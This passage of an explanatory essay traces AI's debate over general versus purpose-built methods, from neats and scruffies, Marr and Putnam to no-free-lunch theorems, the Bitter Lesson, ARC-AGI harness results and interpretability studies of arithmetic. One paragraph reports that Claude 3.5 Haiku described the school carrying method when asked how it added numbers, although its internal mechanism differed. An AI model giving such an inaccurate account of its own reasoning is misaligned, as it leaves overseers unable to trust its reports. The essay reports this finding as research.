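Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. It grew to millions of entries and found some commercial uses, but it did not acquire the general common sense he was aiming for. The outcome fits Putnam's prediction, although finding this out required the kind of test Dennett recommended. The outcome also counts against the idea that enough hand-written knowledge will eventually produce general intelligence.

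### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers called the two sides of this dispute "neats" and "scruffies". Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996), in the newsgroup discussion *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, traced the terms to a 1981 paper by the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson. Abelson credited an unnamed colleague, whom later writers identify as Schank. Neats want things to be orderly and predictable, while scruffies prefer "the rough-and-tumble of life as it comes". Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, notes that histories of early AI often sort researchers into these two groups, or into the similar groups of logicists and proceduralists.

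In the newsgroup discussion, the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalled that the division had existed in the 1970s before it had a name. Researchers at Stanford, where John McCarthy worked, tended to use logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners. Those at MIT, under Minsky and Papert, tended to distrust clean general methods and revolted against one of them, resolution.

Schank moved from Stanford to Yale, where he and Abelson led the best-known scruffy group. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, describes two foundations of their work, conceptual dependency and scripts. Conceptual dependency represents meaning independently of any particular language. It can give "Ann sold Bob a bicycle" and "Bob bought a bicycle from Ann" the same representation. A script lists the usual events in a familiar situation. If a story mentions only that Ann ordered soup and later paid the bill, a restaurant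 script lets the program infer that she probably ate the soup.

The group's programs rephrased newspaper reports, translated between languages and made up stories, while MIT researchers were celebrating programs that could understand stacks of toy blocks. But the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected that Schank had not shown that his scheme was more than "a collection of heuristics that happen to work" on certain examples.

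An earlier program of Abelson's illustrates this danger. He presented it as a general model of political ideology that could take any set of beliefs as data. People called it the "Goldwater machine", after the right-wing American politician Barry Goldwater. Wardrip-Fruin argues that its procedures, as well as its data, contained an ideology. The program tried to dismiss any statement from a source it rated negatively, even if the statement agreed with its data, and it divided the world into good and bad actors. Changing the data alone could not have made it reason like the liberal Adlai Stevenson.

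Minsky (1990) gave the fullest defence of using many methods. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, he argued that no one way of representing knowledge or solving problems is best, and that AI should follow the example of biology instead of physics. Two armchairs of the same shape are equivalent to someone who wants to sit down, but not to someone who has to carry one upstairs, so a system that measures similarity in only one way will fail at some tasks. He also thought that a sentence such as "Mary gave Jack the book" makes people think simultaneously about the scene, the feel of the movement and the motives of the people involved.

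However, Minsky was not defending ad hoc programs. He complained that existing symbolic programs were "far too rigid and specialized". He said that fixing each failure by adding another rule works well at first, but as the rules accumulate, each new one is more likely to interact unexpectedly with the others. He wanted a larger system that could manage several methods and switch between them when one got stuck. Designing such a manager is a general problem that a collection of separate programs does not solve.

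Sloman's argument for scruffiness comes closer to the argument from uncomputability, because it depends on computational limits. A robot will sometimes make mistakes about a complex, changing world. To act quickly, it has to store conclusions it has already drawn, so one mistake can lead to many false beliefs. If it wrongly believes that a bridge is open, for example, it may store dozens of impossible routes. Checking a large store of beliefs for contradictions is intractable, and so is working out exactly which beliefs to undo when a contradiction turns up. Sloman concluded that the mess must grow over time in any brain or computer that is not infinitely fast.

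This is a good reason to expect an intelligent system's beliefs to be untidy, but it does not show that its design must be untidy too. A robot with a simple general design could also fill its memory with mistaken routes. Sloman called his explanation a neat theory of why working systems are scruffy.

### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, had already described the choice between a compact theory and a collection of devices more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr 1977). He distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory explains what a system computes and why, independently of how any machine does it. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its theory stays the same whichever algorithm an engineer uses to compute it.

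Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr thought predicting how a protein folds might be one such problem. At any moment, only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter, but those few are decisive and keep changing. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will probably leave out one that is crucial at some stage.

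Marr warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. Most AI programs of the time were Type 2, and he feared that the many small decisions needed to write a program could obscure the few that would have led to a compact theory. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar asymmetry, though Marr did not make the comparison: one can find a shorter program but cannot in general prove that none exists. His warning applies to Putnam's survey of induction, and even more to anyone who treats failure to find a general method as a reason to stop looking.

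He thought the opposite mistake was just as serious. The vision researcher Bela Julesz had proposed an elegant rule that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. Julesz then found textures that people could not tell apart even though these statistics differed. Marr suspected that the true explanation was an untidy set of processes for grouping lines and spots, which researchers would have to work out one by one. He added that there is a spectrum between the two types.

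He advised working first on problems that probably have a Type 1 theory, and judging Type 2 programs mainly by their performance. Since such a program's only virtue may be that it works, he wrote, it is interesting only if it does. He thought that most well-known early AI programs were too simple to be interesting as theories or performed too poorly to be taken seriously as Type 2 solutions. This is a stricter test than premise 3, which assumes that task-specific methods work.

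### Putnam's closing challenge

Putnam ended his essay with two opposing views of how people learn. On the pessimistic view, a child learns a language much as a young bird acquires its species' song, through an inborn ability that develops in the right surroundings. Simulating this ability might take a vast system of subroutines. On the optimistic view, people use a more or less topic-neutral strategy to learn their language and everything else, without a huge inborn stock of knowledge or specialized abilities. Putnam also mentioned a middle position, in which evolution supplied some general learning strategies and some special-purpose heuristics.

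Putnam allowed that the optimistic view might be right, but he saw nobody in AI or inductive logic with "any interesting ideas" about how a topic-neutral strategy works. This was harsh even in 1988, because Solomonoff had published an exact theory of topic-neutral learning 24 years earlier, although nobody could run it. Supporters of neural networks hoped that larger networks would learn anything learnable without being built for particular tasks. But Papert warned that they had tested their methods only on toy problems and had no analysis showing that the methods would work at a realistic size. Minsky soon added that even a seemingly neutral network contains assumptions about which things are similar.

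Putnam's second strategy required a system that could learn a language and ordinary background knowledge from people, and nobody at the time had a working one. Putnam wrote that it would be time for Daedalus to publish an issue on AI when somebody had an interesting idea about how to learn in this way.

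## Large trained models and the heuristics they learn

Large language models now learn grammar, facts and much everyday knowledge from text, which brings AI much closer to the learning system that Putnam could not find in 1988. Each model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can translate, write code and summarize contracts, although nobody wrote separate rules for those tasks.

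A system built on a large trained model can be ad hoc at three levels: the training method, the engineering around the model (its instructions, memory and tools), and the mechanism the network has learned. A very general training method could still produce a network that does arithmetic with hundreds of unrelated tricks, and an engineer could surround that network with software that works for only one customer.

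### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996 seems to show that no training method is better than any other in general. Suppose that a panel has two switches and a lamp. We have tried three of the four settings, and the lamp stayed dark each time. Two possible worlds fit these observations:

| World | Both off | Only left on | Only right on | Both on (not yet tried) |
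|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| B | dark | dark | dark | lit |

Somebody who predicts "dark" for the last setting is right in world A and wrong in world B. Somebody who predicts "lit" is right only in B. A predictor that answers "lit" with probability q is right with probability 1 − q in A and q in B, so its average over the two worlds is

((1 − q) + q) / 2 = 1/2.

The same is true whatever the lamp did in the first three settings, because two worlds always remain. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any number of unseen cases. If all possible ways of labelling the cases "yes" or "no" count equally, every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases.

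In a 2014 textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a related theorem. For every learning method, there is a task on which that method probably does badly and another method does perfectly. The theorem does not average over worlds, and it is close to Legg's opposite sequence.

Many writers have used these theorems to defend methods built for particular problems. They argue that if a method can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others, engineers should study each problem and pick a method whose assumptions suit it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites four examples from 1999 to 2013.

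But Wolpert's theorem also applies to an engineer who studies the data and then picks a method, because the engineer and the method together turn data into predictions. They too average 50%. Studying a problem helps only if some worlds are more likely than others, and a general method may be able to exploit that difference as well.

### Why real data are easier to learn

Treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that each label was set by a coin toss. Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to show how extreme this assumption is. For n random labels, the chance that some program of n − k bits or fewer can print them all is at most 2^(1−k). Fewer than one set of random labels in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits.

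Real labels are much easier to compress. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten, and 10% in the rest. As with the coin that landed heads 90% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 469,000 bits for a million labels. If a compressed copy of the network takes another 10,000 bits, the total is still less than half a million. A million fair coin tosses would almost never compress that far. Goldblum and colleagues found similar savings in most of the data tables they tried and in two standard collections of small photographs.

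Compression also limits how badly a trained network can do on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the complexity of the trained network in bits and n is the number of training cases. With K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the last term is about 6 percentage points. Nobody can compute K, but the size of any compressed copy of the network is an upper limit on it, and the inequality stays true if we use that larger number. So an uncomputable quantity leads to a guarantee that people can calculate.

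Goldblum and colleagues applied this to networks deliberately mismatched to their data. Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned each row of ordinary tables, such as records of airline delays, into a small picture with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well, and the guarantee accounted for most of their accuracy.

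They also tested whether language models give simple patterns higher probability. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, roughly as in Solomonoff's mixture, and this bias towards simplicity was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained networks with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than coin tosses would.

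The last results concern the choice between methods. Suppose an engineer has 100 million candidate models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 test cases. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with 99% probability, its accuracy on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the test (their formula in fact gives 2.4). A program can make this choice as well as a person can. Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small image network, which did better on small data sets, with a large one, which did better on big data sets, and penalized reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and big data sets.

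These experiments answer the no-free-lunch argument, but they do not show that a general method is best for every task. A convolutional network that predicts tabular data better than chance may do worse than a method designed for tables. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that methods based on decision trees still outperformed neural networks on typical medium-sized tables. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a fixed amount of computation for each input and so fail on some simple problems that require repeated steps.

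Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, develops an idea from the earlier paper, which he co-wrote. He argues that instead of excluding complicated solutions, designers should allow a very wide range of solutions and add a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. For example, a program that fits curves might allow powers of x up to x²⁰ but penalize the higher ones more. With ten data points it will draw a nearly straight line, and with ten thousand it can follow a complicated curve if the data require it. Wilson stresses that the principle is not specific to neural networks, though he thinks they are more universal than most other kinds of model.

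Others put more weight on the task. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the advantage of one network design over another depends heavily on the data and the task. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) describes how astronomers express their assumptions through network design, physical constraints and symmetries. For instance, an astronomer might design a network to give the same answer when a picture of a galaxy is rotated. This design uses expert knowledge, but it isn't ad hoc, because it has a clear justification and applies to many kinds of picture.

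### The Bitter Lesson

Experience had already persuaded some researchers to prefer general methods. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that use computation eventually win "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Most researchers, he wrote, work as if the available computation were constant, which would make using human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.

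If expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with 100 times the computing power, and the cost of computing halves every two years, that advantage lasts about 13 years. This holds only if the general program keeps improving as it gets more computing power, which is why Sutton singled out search and learning.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A program based on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, while many researchers had hoped to succeed by encoding how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves, because the outside world is endlessly complex. These methods only need to find good approximations,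 so the uncomputability of an exact ideal is not an objection to them.

The history is more mixed than the essay suggests. Deep Blue, the chess program that won in 1997, also judged positions by thousands of features that people had chosen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, because people designed the networks and prepared the data. You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson*, an unsigned page, reports a similar objection from historians, that large systems absorbed human knowledge more than they defeated it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the pattern but points out in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that nobody has identified which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold.

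Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models belong partly with the methods that rely on human knowledge and lose out to more general ones. Their training method is still general, because the same procedure works on legal contracts, computer code and recipes.

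### A purpose-built system for ARC-AGI-2

Sutton's claim covers decades, but an engineer may have six months. Results from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, show how long purpose-built engineering stays ahead at the current rate of progress. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, in at most two attempts.

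Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a solver for these puzzles out of three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. As Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, explains, it works in three steps:

1. The models produce up to 29 candidate answers. Eight come from a description of the puzzle in text, ten from a picture of it, and eleven from asking a model to write a program that transforms the grids. If the early candidates agree, the solver skips the rest.
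2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning and choose the two most promising answers.
3. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the solver's attempts.

Reading the reasoning matters because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. Across 167 test grids, the judges chose the correct answer for seven more than a majority vote would have.

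Many of Land's other choices were heuristics that he kept because they worked. He compared nine ways of writing the grids as text, and a poor choice lowered performance by about 10%. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, and he could only guess why. Telling the models to follow a set pattern of reasoning made their ideas less varied, which made the results worse. This fits Sutton's warning against building in human ideas of how to think.

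The solver scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, against 54.2% for the best single model on the leaderboard. ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Within days, Google released an upgrade of Deep Think, a "specialized reasoning mode" (Google, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*), which had a verified score of 84.6%. In July, the general model Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

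Land had submitted his solver on 15 December, so it kept its lead for about two months. He had written that the gap between such a system and the best single model would probably narrow as models improved. While the lead lasted, his engineering was worth almost 19 percentage points, which could easily justify the work for somebody who needed the answers in January. Deep Think is not a pure test of an unaided model either, but Google also offers it for mathematics, physics and programming, so it is specialized for difficult reasoning rather than coloured grids.

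### The software around a model

A language model needs other software, which engineers call a harness, to act. NVIDIA describes the harness as the system that determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use, and how it tracks its progress and recovers from mistakes. The same model can produce very different results in different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 makes the difference easy to see, because it consists of games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with a human. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

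(human moves / AI moves)², with a maximum of 1,

so an AI that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets only 1% for that level.

The same article reports a test of an ad hoc harness, software that people had written by hand for one game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game with the harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help. The comparison covers only two games, but it is a clear example of a method working on the task it was built for and failing on another.

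Other changes to the harness help on every game. The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after each move and, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, deleted its oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarizing the older record instead of deleting it. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

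The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, the company's later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on unpublished games, for different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

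Astra had the same weights in both columns, so the difference comes from the surrounding software. With better memory management, it scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Achieving the best score also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000. Anyone who judged Astra by its standard score would seriously underestimate what an engineer could do with it.

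TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even changing a game's description or removing its pictures as creating a different test, and keeps these details fixed when comparing agents.

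These results support careful engineering, but the engineering that helped Astra was not ad hoc. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejected harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that were available to all users and not developed for it. Keeping notes and summarizing them helps with writing software or planning a wedding as well as with playing games.

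NVIDIA's agent AVO is further evidence that a harness can be general. AVO first spent seven days improving a program for the company's chips, trying more than 500 ideas and producing versions up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. The engineers then connected it to ARC-AGI-3, changing only the tools and scoring for the new task. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO scored 100% on the public games. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for Opus 5 in its standard harness, but it used unpublished games and a different reasoning setting, so the difference between the scores does not measure AVO's contribution. The result would be more convincing on games that nobody outside ARC Prize had seen.

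General-purpose training can also be narrower than it looks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This does not prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, but a company that did so would be building an ad hoc system through its choice of data, even if its training procedure was general.

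ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat, then one to predict where the guards would go, and it checked these predictions against what happened. These programs were strictly ad hoc, since each was for a single game. But a general model wrote them during play, without human labour, and it wrote different ones for other games. So the argument from uncomputability could be right that many tasks are best done by special-purpose programs, but wrong that engineers should write those programs one by one.

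### A bag of heuristics

Some special-purpose methods are inside the network itself. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, examines whether several language models add, subtract, multiply and divide using memorized answers or a learned general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying.

The researchers first ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of one part with that part's activity on a different problem, and checked whether the answer changed. This identified the parts that mattered for arithmetic. They then examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, and recorded which problems activated each one and which answers it made more likely.

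Many of the important neurons followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, made the answers "5", "05" and "005" more likely, and the researchers classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern 005. It also made some apparently unrelated numbers more likely, including 948 and 891. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular rule, the model did worse mainly on problems where that rule applied. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" that together favour the right answer, rather than memorization or a general algorithm.

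To see how this can work, take 47 + 38 and suppose that only two rules apply. One favours answers between 80 and 89, and the other favours answers that end in 5:

| Possible answer | Between 80 and 89 | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 83 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither rule can identify the answer, but the correct one gets the most support.

Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match what the researchers had seen inside it.

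Combining a rough estimate with the correct last digit can give an exact answer. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the only number in that range with the right last digit. The method fails only when the estimate is too rough, as it may be for long numbers. A collection of heuristics can therefore be completely reliable on one range of problems and unreliable just outside it, and somebody who tests only the first range will not notice.

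Other studies have found mechanisms that look more like general algorithms. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network had learned to add numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported a version of this method in three medium-sized language models. For example, on a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The position at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15.

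The two descriptions may be compatible, because a neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 could get its information from such a dial. It is still unclear how much of a large model consists of tricks, and arithmetic may not be typical of what the models do with language.

The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in the models resemble the collection of devices that the argument from uncomputability recommends and that Putnam feared AI would need. But a general training method produced them, without people writing any of them, in the same run in which the models learned French spelling and the plot of *Hamlet*. An engineer who sees that a model's multiplication is unreliable can let it use a calculator instead of finding and repairing the responsible neurons.

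### Networks trained on random programs

Researchers have also tried to approximate Solomonoff's ideal directly through training. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs for a universal machine. They hoped the networks would learn a strategy for predicting almost any computable pattern.

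The earlier example with four programs, whose weights were in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1 to 8, shows why this can work. If a computer draws programs in proportion to these weights, about 13 of every 21 training sequences begin with 0, and in about 9 of those 13 the next bit is also 0. A network that minimizes its average prediction error will therefore learn to give a second 0 a probability of 9/13. This is the same as the mixture's prediction, but the network can produce it without running any of the programs.

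Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the length and running time of the programs that produced their training data, so even a perfect network would learn only a computable substitute for the full mixture. They compared several kinds of network and found that larger ones generally predicted better. Large transformers trained on the random programs' output also did well on other kinds of sequence. The researchers concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

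This is the closest anyone has come to using Solomonoff's theory as a recipe for training a modern network. Legg's theorem still applies, since the trained network is a computable predictor and there is a sequence in which every symbol differs from the one it predicts. The research also does not show that ordinary language models work this way. They learn from text, where simple patterns are common for reasons unrelated to random programs.

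Nobody can give a network unlimited capacity or train it perfectly, so its predictions will only approximate those of the mixture it is learning. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far the ideal's guarantees hold for such approximations, including when networks learn from a limited number of sequences. This is difficult because training reduces the average error, while Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable source separately.

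Suppose that one program generates a millionth of the training sequences. The exact mixture gives that program's sequence a probability of at least one in a million, so it never needs more than about 20 bits to encode it. Suppose also that a network uses, on average, only a thousandth of a bit more per sequence than the mixture does. If all of that excess fell on this one program, the network would need about 1,000 extra bits for the program's sequence. It could then make many mistakes on that sequence even though its average is nearly perfect. To protect the patterns that matter to them, designers have to make those patterns common in the training data or test for them separately.
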